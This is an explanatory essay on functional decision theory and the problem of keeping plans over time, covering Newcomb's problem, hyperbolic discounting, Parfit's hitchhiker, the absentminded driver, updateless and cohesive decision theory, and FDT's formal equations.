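# Functional decision theory and the consistency of preferences over time

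## Consistent and inconsistent preferences over time

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) proposes a theory of rational choice, functional decision theory (FDT), in which an agent should act as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or someone predicts it. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that such an agent always acts as it would have committed itself in advance to act, so it doesn't need to make binding commitments and doesn't want to back out of its plans. Critics reply that the agent keeps its plans only by acting against what it now knows or wants, and that in some situations it fails to keep them at all.

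Since the 1950s, long before functional decision theory (FDT) was proposed, economists have used mathematics to study how people back out of their own plans, mostly plans for spending and saving. Philosophers later asked what rationality requires of people who make choices over time. The debate over FDT takes its vocabulary from this work and many of its examples from Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a predictor and two boxes.

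### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Most theories of rational choice start from expected utility. Utility is a number that represents how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and the rule is to choose the act with the highest expected utility. If an agent's utility equals her money, a one-in-ten chance of $50 is worth $5 to her, so she should pay $4 for it but refuse to pay $6.

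Written out, the expected utility of an act *a* is

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*. The trouble is in the word "if", which has more than one reading. In most of life the readings agree. Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969, pulls them apart.

An agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only box B. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time has already predicted her choice and gone away. It put $1,000,000 in box B if it predicted that she would take only that box, and otherwise left the box empty.

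In evidential decision theory (EDT), the "if" expresses ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely each outcome is given that the agent has performed the act. Learning that she took only box B makes it 99% likely that the box was full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000. Under EDT she should therefore one-box, because learning that she had done so would be the best news.

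Causal decision theory (CDT) takes the "if" to be about what the act causes. Nothing she does now can change the contents of box B. If *p* is her probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *p* is. CDT therefore recommends two-boxing. Agents who reason this way usually find box B empty, because the predictor can follow the reasoning too. Defenders of CDT accept this, but reply that the predictor rewards irrationality and that the two-boxer made the best choice given the boxes in front of her.

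A CDT agent's answer also depends on when she is asked. Suppose someone offers her a contract, the day before the prediction, that will force her to leave box A behind. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that she would eagerly sign, because signing then causes the predictor to fill the other box. Once the predictor has gone, she wants both boxes and would like to get out of the contract, although her desire for money has not changed.

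### When a plan survives

An agent is dynamically consistent if, when the time comes, she still prefers to carry out the plan she judged best in advance. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) states the idea more precisely: "A plan is rationally choosable iff it is rationally implementable" ("iff" means "if and only if"). A plan is choosable if an agent who could settle everything in advance, and was sure she would follow through, could rationally choose it. It is implementable if she could rationally take each step when she comes to it. The CDT agent's plan to take only box B is choosable on the day before the prediction but not implementable on the day after. A plan can also be implementable but not choosable, when each step looks rational on its own but nobody would have picked the whole plan.

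Schwarz expects choosing a whole plan and choosing one step at a time to give the same result only under three conditions. The agent's basic desires about the world must stay fixed, she must revise her beliefs by the standard rule as evidence comes in, and she must know that she will choose rationally at every step. Even then, he doesn't think a mismatch has to be a flaw. A person choosing a whole plan imagines that she controls all of its steps, but she controls only the current one, and in this respect her later choices are like someone else's. Similarly, two suspects who each inform on the other may both have done as well as they could, although both would have been better off if neither had talked. So it is already disputed whether a theory of rationality should ensure dynamic consistency.

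### Two shapes of impatience

The best-studied cause of inconsistency is the way people discount delayed rewards. Suppose someone values a future sum at its amount divided by one plus the delay in days. Offered $100 today or $150 tomorrow, she compares 100/1 = 100 with 150/2 = 75 and takes the $100. Ten days earlier, the same payments were ten and eleven days away, worth 100/11 = 9.1 and 150/12 = 12.5, and she would have chosen to wait. Her preference switches from the $150 to the $100 when the smaller payment is one day away, at which point both are worth 50.

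This is hyperbolic discounting. Her preferences are time-inconsistent because she ranks the same two options differently at different times, which disrupts her earlier plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites psychological experiments suggesting that people and other animals often discount in a way that produces such reversals.

An exponential discounter multiplies a reward by the same fraction for every day of delay. With a fraction of 0.6, which is very impatient, she values the $100 today at 100 and tomorrow's $150 at 90, so she takes the $100. Ten days earlier she valued them at about 0.60 and 0.54, so she would have chosen the $100 then too. The second value is always nine-tenths of the first, because each extra day of delay multiplies both by 0.6. Under hyperbolic discounting, the ratio of the larger reward's value to the smaller's is 1.5 × (d +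 1)/(d + 2), where *d* is the number of days until the smaller payment. This ratio drops below one as *d* falls towards zero.

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, the economist Strotz (1955) considered a person who spreads a fixed stock of consumption over a period, faces no risk or surprises, and can reconsider the plan at every moment. He proved that the plan that is best at the start stays best at every later moment if and only if the person discounts at a constant rate. As he explained, under a constant rate the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1956 as in 1957, so the later decision confirms the earlier one.

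Strotz distinguished weight given to a calendar date from weight that depends on distance from the present. He might give extra weight to champagne on September 26 because that is his birthday. That weight stays with the date as it approaches, so it doesn't make his preferences inconsistent. Weight that depends on distance from the present shifts as time passes, which can make his preferences inconsistent. Consistent preferences can still be impatient. The exponential discounter with her fraction of 0.6 will never save anything, but she is consistent because she never plans to save and then changes her mind.

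### Ulysses and the Sirens

Strotz opened his article with lines from the *Odyssey* in which Ulysses tells his crew to bind him, and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release. The Sirens' song lures sailors to their deaths. Before he hears it, Ulysses would most like to hear the song and sail on. His second choice is to sail on without hearing it, and he ranks steering for the Sirens far below both. Once he hears them, he will most want to steer for them.

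In *Rational Self-Commitment*, Verbeek (2007) distinguishes several readings of the story by imagining a Ulysses who walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He might prefer to go home throughout, in which case he has nothing to decide in advance. He might suffer weakness of will, which philosophers usually understand as a lapse of rationality. Or he might stay perfectly rational while his preferences change. The last reading is the difficult one, because on the orthodox theory a man who acts on his strongest preference at the time is doing what he should.

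A naive Ulysses plans to listen to the Sirens and sail past, but he takes no precautions, so he turns the ship toward them when he hears their song. The "spendthrift" Strotz described makes the same mistake with money. He keeps drawing up good budgets and never notices that he doesn't follow them.

A sophisticated Ulysses foresees the change in his preferences and plans around it. He rules out the plan to listen unbound and then sail past, since he knows he won't follow it, and chooses the best remaining option. With no rope on board, that option is to stop his ears with wax, so he gets home but misses the song. Strotz called this the strategy of consistent planning.

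If Ulysses has rope, he can do better by precommitment, which means taking a step now that forces or strongly induces the later choice. Tied to the mast, he hears the song and survives. Strotz thought such devices were common in ordinary life. He took his own academic salary in twelve instalments when he could have had it in nine, and gave up the interest. He was puzzled that people don't precommit more often, and he attributed this to uncertainty, since a person unsure of her future tastes and opportunities will also give something up to keep her options open. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, adds that a suitable device may be hard to find, and that a procrastinator can put off looking for one.

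The philosopher Edward McClennen (1990), in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, defended another possibility, resolute choice. A resolute Ulysses stays at the tiller with his hands free. He hears the song and wants to turn, but holds his course because that was the plan. He gets everything he would have gotten tied to the mast, without needing the rope. This advantage matters to McClennen's case because relying on outside help can leave an agent worse off. In the chapter *The feasibility of resolute choice*, he describes sophisticated choosers who pay someone a modest fee for help and end up with a plan that leaves them worse off however events turn out. His main concern was agents who become inconsistent because their way of evaluating options departs from expected utility. He regarded Strotz's overvaluing of the near future as a special case.

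Strotz held that if a plan is no longer the best one, the fact that it once was is no reason to follow it. Verbeek reports that the social theorist Jon Elster doubts that resolute choice, sticking to a plan despite a changed preference, is even possible. If preferring one thing to another just means choosing it when offered both, nobody can choose against a preference. Verbeek and Andreou both treat a preference as a comparative evaluation instead, so Ulysses can judge the Sirens more attractive and still sail on.

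That makes resolute choice possible but does not make it right, and its defenders give different reasons for thinking it is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McClennen and the philosopher David Gauthier assess ways of deliberating rather than single acts, so the rational act is whichever one the most beneficial way of deliberating leads to. Yudkowsky and Soares list Gauthier among their forerunners. Verbeek gives a narrower defence, that Ulysses may stick to his decision because he has grounds to distrust the judgement he will make while hearing the song. This is plausible for Ulysses, but it does not apply to the agent facing Newcomb's boxes, who is as clear-headed after the prediction as before it.

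### Four ways for a plan to come undone

The impatient chooser, Ulysses and the CDT agent all abandon a plan, but for different reasons, and a theory that helps one may not help another.

Tastes or discounting can change. The woman who takes the $100 values the same two payments differently than she did ten days before, though she has learned nothing new. Strotz stressed that such a person need not have changed in any unexpected way. She still uses the same discount function, but now measures each delay from a later date.

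New information can make an agent abandon a plan even when its goals haven't changed. Usually it doesn't, because a good plan already allows for what the agent might learn. Someone who decides to carry an umbrella if the forecast is bad has chosen a policy, a rule that assigns an action to each observation she might make. The value of a policy in advance is the sum, over the possible observations, of each one's probability times the expected utility of the action assigned to it. As long as those probabilities don't depend on the policy, she maximizes the total by maximizing each term, so the best action for a bad forecast is the same before and after she hears it. This argument fails when somebody predicts her policy and acts on the prediction, because what she observes then depends on how she would respond to it. In Newcomb's problem, a CDT agent abandons its earlier plan after learning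 only that the prediction has already been made.

A plan can also fail because who or where "I" am changes. Indexical preferences are preferences about what happens to "me" or "now", so what they are about depends on who has them and when. Suppose a machine will copy someone tonight and one of the two copies will receive a prize. Today she may want the copies to share it. Tomorrow the copy with the prize may want it for "me", which now refers only to that copy. Schwarz's condition excludes such cases because the desires it holds fixed are "uncentred", meaning they are about what the world is like rather than one's own place in it. These cases are hard to separate from discounting, because the time picked out by a wish for money soon after *now* also changes as time passes.

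Finally, new goals can replace the old ones. Verbeek describes Mark, an 11-year-old who finds girls repulsive but has noticed that slightly older boys come to like them. Verbeek thinks Mark should not resolve now to avoid girls for life, because he has no reason to expect his judgement to be bad at 16, when different things really will be good for him. Schwarz, in *Aggregating utility across time* (2024), holds more generally that the preferences relevant to a choice are those the agent has when she makes it, and that she should treat her future self as she would treat another agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, inconsistency may be inevitable if a change is so deep that no lasting concerns survive it.

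Yudkowsky and Soares built FDT mainly for plans that an agent might abandon after getting new information. In their central cases, the agent's preferences stay the same, but she learns something that makes her plan look pointless, such as seeing that a box is full. They argue for the theory partly on the grounds that its followers never expect learning more to make them worse off. They discuss self-control only briefly, near the end, using an agent who wants to be fit but hates the gym. She doesn't discount the future either, since she values fitness at a fixed $1,000,000 and skipping a session at $1,000. Under CDT she stays at home because no single visit seems to settle whether she will go again.

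## Plans abandoned by agents whose goals have not changed, 1978 to 2010

An agent can drop a good plan even if her tastes, goals and patience stay the same. In 1978 the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in the boxes before she chooses. Even under EDT, she should then take both, although a day earlier she would have paid to commit herself to taking only one. Over the next three decades, philosophers and economists found more such cases and disagreed about whether they reveal a fault in the usual theories or just bad luck for the agents. By 2010 there were two new theories under which an agent should act as she would have bound herself to act.

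### The hitchhiker's promise

The best-known case comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit's car has broken down in the desert at night. A stranger stops, and Parfit offers a reward for a lift, payable once he gets home. He can't lie convincingly, because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver wants $1,000 and cannot enforce payment, but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Death in the desert counts as a loss of $1,000,000.

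Suppose, then, that the driver judges correctly 99 times in 100 whether a passenger will pay. A passenger who will pay expects to lose

0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990,

where the second term covers the occasions when the driver wrongly takes her for a liar. A passenger who won't pay gets a free ride 1% of the time and dies otherwise, so she expects to lose 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. In the desert, anyone would rather be the kind of person who pays.

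Once the hitchhiker reaches the city, a CDT agent sees that she is safe and that paying would cause only the loss of $1,000, so she keeps the money. An EDT agent also keeps it, because she already knows she got the lift and paying would give her no new evidence about it. Both agents can foresee this while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay. The driver, whose decision depends on what they would do in the city, nearly always leaves them in the desert.

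Many people feel that the passenger ought to pay, but some of that feeling may come from gratitude or honesty, which the case excludes. Greene (2013) spells out in *Rationality and Success* that she must care only about getting home and keeping her money, and must have no way to bind herself. If she expected to feel terrible about cheating her rescuer, paying might well be rational under CDT, and she would get her lift. Greene uses this point against the common reply that such cases punish people for being rational, since the driver cares only about whether the passenger pays, not how she decides.

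Greene finds the same structure in a story that David Gauthier adapted from Hume, about two farmers who would both gain by helping each other with the harvest. The farmer whose crop ripens first has nothing to gain from helping once his own is in, and a neighbour who foresees this won't help him. The structure also appears wherever people decide on parole, tenure or a security clearance by guessing how someone will behave afterwards. The guesses don't have to be very accurate. In Newcomb's problem with the usual sums, one-boxers come out ahead on average if the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. The predictor and the person predicted can also be the same. A runner gets herself out of the door by promising to run three laps instead of her usual four, but if she predicts that after three she will decide to carry on, the promise stops working and she stays at home.

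Changing her plans harms a CDT agent when someone predicts her act, but not when someone only detects her intention. The philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a billionaire who pays an agent $1,000,000 if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day, but she doesn't have to drink it to get the money. Greene thinks this "toxin puzzle" gives a CDT agent no special trouble, since if she has some way to form the intention, she can do so before midnight and drop it afterwards. If the billionaire instead paid her only if she was predicted to drink, a good predictor would foresee that she would change her mind, and she would get nothing.

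### Two exits that look the same

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), presents the paradox of the absentminded driver, in which a man can abandon his plan even though no one predicts anything. He sits in a bar, planning his drive home. If he leaves the highway at the first exit, he reaches a disastrous area, worth 0 to him. The second exit takes him home, worth 4. If he passes both, he has to spend the night in a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he won't remember whether he has already passed another.

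Since he can't tell the exits apart, he can't plan to pass one and take the other. Always exiting gives him 0 and never exiting gives him 1. He does better by leaving it to chance. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, he gets home with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and reaches the motel with probability *p*², so the plan is worth

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is highest at *p* = 2/3, where it comes to 4/3.

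Now he is on the road and an exit comes up. If he made this trip many times with *p* = 2/3, he would reach the first exit every time and the second on two trips out of three, so three-fifths of his arrivals at an exit would be at the first. Piccione and Rubinstein therefore find it natural for him to have a credence, or degree of belief, of 3/5 that this is the first exit. If he reconsiders *p* from here, the value is

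3/5 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*p*),

because at the second exit he gets 4 for leaving and 1 for going on. This is highest at *p* = 1/3. Switching from 2/3 to 1/3 seems to raise his prospects from 1.6 to 1.8. But a driver who follows this advice at every exit averages only 1, no better than if he had never tried to get home.

Piccione and Rubinstein stressed that this isn't an ordinary inconsistency over time. His preferences are the same as they were in the bar, and he was certain all along that he would reach an exit, so he learns nothing new by arriving at one. Updating his credence doesn't solve the problem. If he decides to continue with probability 1/3, his credence in being at the first exit should rise to 3/4, and the best probability of continuing then becomes 1/2, and so on. The revisions stop only when he continues with probability 4/9, for which the expected payoff is about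 1.19.

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that the considerations at the planning stage and on the road do differ, but that there is no paradox or inconsistency. At any exit the driver decides only about that exit, so he should treat his behaviour at the other one as given. Suppose he will continue there with probability 2/3. He is then at the first exit with probability 3/5 and at the second with probability 2/5. Leaving now is worth 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5. Going on is worth 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1, which is also 8/5, where the 2 is his expected payoff if the second exit is still ahead of him. Since the two are worth the same, he has no reason to depart from the plan. The same three economists wrote in *The Forgetful Passenger* that, in general, what is optimal at the planning stage is also optimal at the action stage.

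Piccione and Rubinstein had worked through this solution themselves, crediting conversations with Aumann, and they weren't sure it settled the matter. It assumes that the driver's choice now doesn't affect what he does at the other exit. One could also assume that he will do the same at both exits, which leads back to 4/9. They found both assumptions intuitive but thought neither was valid in every case.

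They also suggested a different diagnosis, which seems closer to the root of the problem. In the standard theory, probabilities attach to states of the world that don't depend on what the agent chooses. "I am at the second exit" is not such a state, because whether he gets there depends on what he does at the first. The calculation on the road holds the 3/5 fixed while varying the probability that produced it. If he thinks of himself as choosing for both exits at once, he doesn't need the 3/5, since the formula he used in the bar already counts both. An older reading of such problems, which Piccione and Rubinstein take from a 1957 paper by Isbell, replaces the forgetful man with an organisation that has to give the same instructions to several agents in different places. Few people would advise the organisation to let each agent change the instructions based on a guess about which agent he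 was.

### Losses that a rope would have prevented

The hitchhiker would be fine if she could bind herself, as Ulysses did, and so would the driver if he could fix his odds before leaving the bar. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, concluded from such cases that the agents' theory of choice is not at fault. They use "binding" to mean irrevocable precommitment, which Schwarz describes as turning one's future self into an automaton.

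"Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding" (2004), by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, describes a case in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before. He offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, so that he has offered them all within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, God will expel her from Eden, which is worth −10 to her. Taking one more piece never turns a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so whatever she does about the others, she is better off taking the one on offer. She therefore takes them all and ends up with −9. If she could have bound herself to taking only the first hundred pieces, she would have had nearly the whole apple and stayed in Eden. Arntzenius and his colleagues think that Eve isn't irrational,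 and that in some situations rational agents do badly because they can't bind themselves.

In *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), the philosopher Christopher Meacham turned this into a general claim, the Binding Principle, and the originators of the idea confirmed to him that it was their view. Under the principle, an odd result does not count against a theory of choice if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. Meacham showed that the principle would excuse a good deal. One of his examples is a series of ten baseball games in which the Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on the Yankees gains $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox gains $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it. An EDT agent backs the Red Sox either way, because she would rather win $2 than $1 and would rather lose $1 than $2. She can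 expect to finish $7 down, while a CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and can expect to finish $7 up. If the EDT agent could have bound herself before hearing any predictions, she would have committed to betting on the Yankees.

CDT benefits less from the principle. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem made its prediction before the agent was born, no contract she signs can cause a better prediction, so a CDT agent takes both boxes even if she can bind herself, and ends up with $1,000. Defenders of CDT who blame the hitchhiker's loss on her inability to bind herself need a different explanation for this case.

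Meacham rejects the principle anyway. An agent who can bind herself has extra options, so she faces a different problem from Eve's. Eve would have been all right if she could have bound herself, but how a theory does in that problem is irrelevant to how it does in the one she faces. The ability to bind oneself would be useful, but so would omniscience, and nobody excuses a theory's bad results by pointing out that they arise only for agents who don't know everything. Greene adds that a passenger with enough charm could talk any driver into giving her a lift, but it doesn't follow that drivers who leave people in the desert are punishing them for a lack of charm.

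Meacham accepts a weaker claim, that if no theory could avoid a bad result without binding, the result shouldn't count against any particular theory. To show that this doesn't rescue CDT and EDT, he supplies a theory that avoids the losses without binding. He concludes only that the losses count against the standard theories, which might still be the best available overall.

Yudkowsky and Soares name Simon Burgess and James Joyce as causal decision theorists who accept the inconsistency and hold that it can be rational. On this view, an agent can be right to sign a contract to take one box before the prediction and right to want both boxes after it. Burgess (2012), in *Newcomb's problem and its conditional evidence*, compares the problem with the toxin puzzle and argues that in both an agent can have a reason to intend something without having a reason to do it. This defence is stronger than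 the Binding Principle because it doesn't depend on overlooking the hitchhiker's death. On this view, her death is the result of having been right, at each moment, about what to do next. Whether that is acceptable depends on whether a theory of rationality should assess single choices or the whole series of choices it produces, which can't be settled from the cases themselves.

### Choosing from an earlier point of view

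If the losses do count against CDT and EDT, the obvious remedy is to have the agent keep any plan that was worth making. Gauthier proposed something close to this. As Greene restates it, an agent should carry out the later steps of a plan if following that plan maximized expected utility at some earlier time. Under this rule, the hitchhiker pays because a plan to pay was best in the desert.

The proposal doesn't specify which earlier time counts. Just after the driver has made up her mind, the best plan is already not to pay. Greene adds a second predictor to Newcomb's problem to show that the agent can't simply use any earlier moment at which some plan was best. One psychologist gives the agent $1,000,000 if he predicts that she will turn down an extra $1,000. Even earlier, a colleague gave her $1,000,000,000 if the colleague predicted that she would accept the $1,000. Between the two predictions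 the best plan is to refuse the $1,000, and before both it is to accept, so the rule gives contradictory advice. McClennen's resolute chooser has a definite reference point, the moment when she made her resolution, but this doesn't help her in a case she had no warning of. Greene argues that agents should judge plans from the beginning, either of their lives or of everything.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, had got there by a different route. In 2009 he proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in a post on LessWrong, an online forum where people were trying to repair the paradoxes of CDT and EDT. A UDT agent chooses a whole policy, and she judges policies by her prior, the probabilities she held before making any of the observations they cover. She follows the policy π that maximizes

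Σ P(*o* if π) × U(*o*),

where P is the prior and stays the prior whatever she has seen since. Dai read the "if" roughly as EDT does, so a policy can be good news about a prediction as well as a cause of something.

The first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, had a flaw because it chose each action separately, using prior probabilities. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and lets her choose between $10 and $20. They also simulate what she would have chosen if the coin had landed the other way, and if the two answers differ, she gets nothing. An agent who chooses only her response to heads has to guess her response to tails, and if she guesses $10, her best choice is also $10. UDT 1.1 instead compares whole policies and selects "$20 either way", which pays the most.

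The case that best separates UDT from its rivals is counterfactual mugging. Omega, an imaginary and perfectly reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. In advance, a policy of paying is worth

½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950,

and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. The coin lands tails. Omega explains all this and asks for the money. CDT and EDT agents refuse, since paying now costs $100 and brings in nothing. A UDT agent pays.

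The UDT agent's payment is harder to defend than the hitchhiker's. When the hitchhiker pays her $1,000, she is alive because she was going to pay it. The UDT agent knows she will never get anything for her $100, because she would have received the $10,000 only if events had gone differently.

CDT and EDT agents would both have agreed to pay if asked early enough, but their deadlines differ, as LessWrong's entry on UDT explains. Suppose Omega makes its prediction by scanning the agent and running a copy. A CDT agent will commit to paying only before the scan, while her commitment can still cause the copy to pay. An EDT agent will commit at any time until she learns how the coin landed, provided she thinks her choice is good evidence about the copy's. If the agent suspects that she might herself be the copy, she can have ordinary reasons to pay under both theories.

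UDT also changes which threats it makes sense to carry out. Say Alice has threatened to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount. Standard game theory treats revenge as irrational at this point, since she can only lose by it. Under UDT she should take revenge, as long as people rarely steal from someone with that policy, because then she seldom has to act on it.

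Meacham reached almost the same rule through the argument about binding. In his cohesive decision theory the agent evaluates strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem she might face, where a problem consists of her credences, her utilities and her options at the time. The value of a strategy *S* is

Σ *ic*(*w* if *S*) × *iu*(*w*),

where the sum runs over possible worlds *w*, and *ic* and *iu* are her initial credences and initial utilities. She does whatever the best strategy prescribes for the problem in front of her. The "if" can be causal or evidential, which gives two versions of the theory. Meacham also offers a variant that uses her present utilities, along with her present estimate of what her initial credences were. The choice matters if her goals change, since under the original formula she goes on serving the goals she started with.

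### Consistency by construction

A CDT agent changes her mind because the quantities she maximizes change. In the desert she uses probabilities on which the driver's decision is still open, and in the city she uses probabilities on which it is settled. A UDT agent always uses the same prior, utilities and set of policies, so the same policy always ranks highest. Her observations determine which action the policy prescribes but don't affect which policy is best. As long as she breaks ties the same way each time, her own calculation never favours abandoning the plan.

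This kind of consistency is easy to achieve, since someone who always followed whichever policy came first in the alphabet would have it too. UDT and cohesive decision theory therefore also need the claim that an agent should judge policies from her prior. Critics object that she has no reason to do what looks good according to credences she no longer has. Meacham answers that this objection begs the question if "reasonable" just means maximizing expected utility by one's current credences. In his view, a theory is justified by giving intuitively correct verdicts. That is fair, but the theory then has to give the right verdicts in particular cases, and a person whom Omega has just asked for $100 may have different intuitions from a person who has just got out of the desert.

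It also isn't obvious which credences to use. Meacham thinks it would be arbitrary to use the ones a person happened to have first. He prefers "ur-priors", either the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence or the initial credences of an ideal subject in her situation. Greene objects that someone with no evidence wouldn't know the date. Suppose the driver makes her judgement on July 1, 2013. If the date is earlier than that, a plan to pay can still get the agent her lift, but if it is later, the plan can only lose her $1,000. With a near-perfect driver, paying is then best only if her ur-prior gives at least a one-in-a-thousand chance that the date is early enough, and at even odds she should refuse any fare above $500,000. But the objection seems to depend on reading the "if" causally. On the evidential reading, a strategy of paying is good news about the driver's judgement whatever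 the date.

The construction works only if the agent's utilities stay fixed and aren't indexical, and it assumes that the agent will do what the policy prescribes. Meacham describes an alcoholic who enjoys the atmosphere at her local bar but believes she will start drinking if she goes. According to standard theory, she should stay away. She should go according to cohesive decision theory, because going and not drinking is the better strategy and the formula doesn't include how likely she is to stick to it. Naive Ulysses made the same mistake of choosing a plan without considering whether he would follow it.

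Finally, the agent has to know what follows from each policy, including what she will conclude in situations she hasn't met. According to LessWrong's entry, this requires a theory of logical uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about facts already settled by logic or mathematics, and no one has properly formalized such a theory. This matters little with an ordinary coin, because a sensible prior gives heads and tails half each. If Omega bets on a digit of pi instead, it is unclear how much arithmetic the agent should pretend not to know.

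## What functional decision theory claims, 2017 to 2020

Under updateless decision theory and Meacham's cohesive theory, an agent keeps to her plans because she ranks policies from her prior. The formulas of both theories still contain the troublesome "if". Meacham allowed it to be causal or evidential, and Dai read it roughly as EDT does. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed another reading. They treat a choice as the output of a mathematical function, which gives the same output wherever it is computed.

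### One function in several places

A decision function takes an agent's beliefs, goals and observations as input and outputs an action. Under FDT, the agent thinks of her deliberation as one run of such a function, and asks which output of that function would lead to the best outcome. Under CDT, she would ask which act would cause the best outcome, and under EDT, which act would be the best news.

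Suppose two people who reason in exactly the same way sit in separate rooms, and each chooses whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, they get $1,000,000 each, and if both defect, they get $1,000 each. If only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. A CDT agent defects, because defecting gets her $1,000 more whatever the other person does. The other person reasons the same way, so they get $1,000 each. An FDT agent reasons that she will get $1,000,000 if their shared reasoning leads them to cooperate and $1,000 if it leads them to defect, so she cooperates.

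Yudkowsky and Soares explain the connection between the twins with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, although neither affects the other. Two events are subjunctively dependent when both depend on the output of the same function, as the two displays depend on the same sum. One event may also cause the other, as when a scribe copies down a calculator's answer and would have written something else if the answer had been different. A coincidental match, such as both calculators being pink, is not subjunctive dependence, because the colour of one doesn't depend on the colour of the other.

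A good predictor is related to the agent roughly as the two calculators are related to each other, because she bases her prediction on a model of how the agent decides. If the model is imperfect, her prediction still depends on how the agent decides, but less strongly.

Other correlations don't involve the agent's decision function. In the smoking lesion problem, smoking is harmless, but a lesion gives people both a taste for smoking and cancer. An EDT agent who reasons in the simplest way doesn't smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. An FDT agent smokes, because whether she has the lesion doesn't depend on her decision function's output. To show that this case differs from Newcomb's problem, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a CDT agent who would sign a contract to leave the $1,000 behind would refuse one that stopped her smoking, since it wouldn't improve her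 health. They still consider the lesion problem badly confused, because it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires, and they advise philosophers to stop using it.

### The equations

A CDT agent, as Yudkowsky and Soares formalize her, needs three things. *P* is her probability distribution, *G* is a graph with arrows running from causes to effects, and *x* is what she has observed. She then chooses

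CDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(V | do(ACT = *a*), OBS = *x*).

Here V is the utility of the outcome and E is its expected value under *P*. ACT and OBS are the variables for her physical action and her observation, and "argmax" picks the available action *a* with the highest expected value. The operator "do", from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, sets ACT to *a*, updates everything downstream of ACT in the graph and leaves everything else unchanged. In Newcomb's problem the contents of box B are not downstream of ACT, so they stay the same whichever action she considers.

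An FDT agent chooses

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmax over *a* of E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*)).

The expression FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) means two things here. On the left, it is the action she takes. Inside "do", it names a variable in her model that represents her decision function's output for these inputs. She can reason about that variable without knowing its value, just as she can reason about a sum before working it out. Her graph also contains more than a CDT agent's, with arrows from the function's output to everything that depends on it, including her action and any prediction of it.

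The condition OBS = *x* no longer appears on the right-hand side. A CDT agent discards every possibility that conflicts with what she sees and bases her choice on those that remain. An FDT agent's model has a separate variable for her output on each observation she might make, such as "my output on seeing a full box" and "my output on seeing an empty box". What she sees determines which of these variables she sets, but she keeps the other possibilities in her calculation, so she gets the same answer after looking as she would have before.

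### A full box in plain view

In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, both boxes are see-through. Box A holds $1,000. The predictor has put $1,000,000 in box B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only box B *on seeing it full*. In *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) consider a predictor who instead tries to predict how many boxes the agent will take. An agent who takes one box when the million is missing and two when it is there would make this predictor wrong every time. To avoid the contradiction, the prediction has to depend on the agent's rule for responding to what the boxes contain.

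Suppose the agent sees that box B is full. Under CDT and EDT she compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. Under FDT she sets her output on seeing a full box and works out what follows. Let *q* be her probability that she would take both boxes if box B were empty. If her output on seeing a full box is to take only box B, a 99% accurate predictor usually fills it, and she expects

0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*.

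If her output is to take both, the predictor usually leaves box B empty, and she expects

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*.

She gains nothing by leaving the $1,000 when box B is empty, so *q* should be 1. Her expected payoff is then $990,010 if she takes only box B when it is full and $11,000 if she takes both, so she takes only box B.

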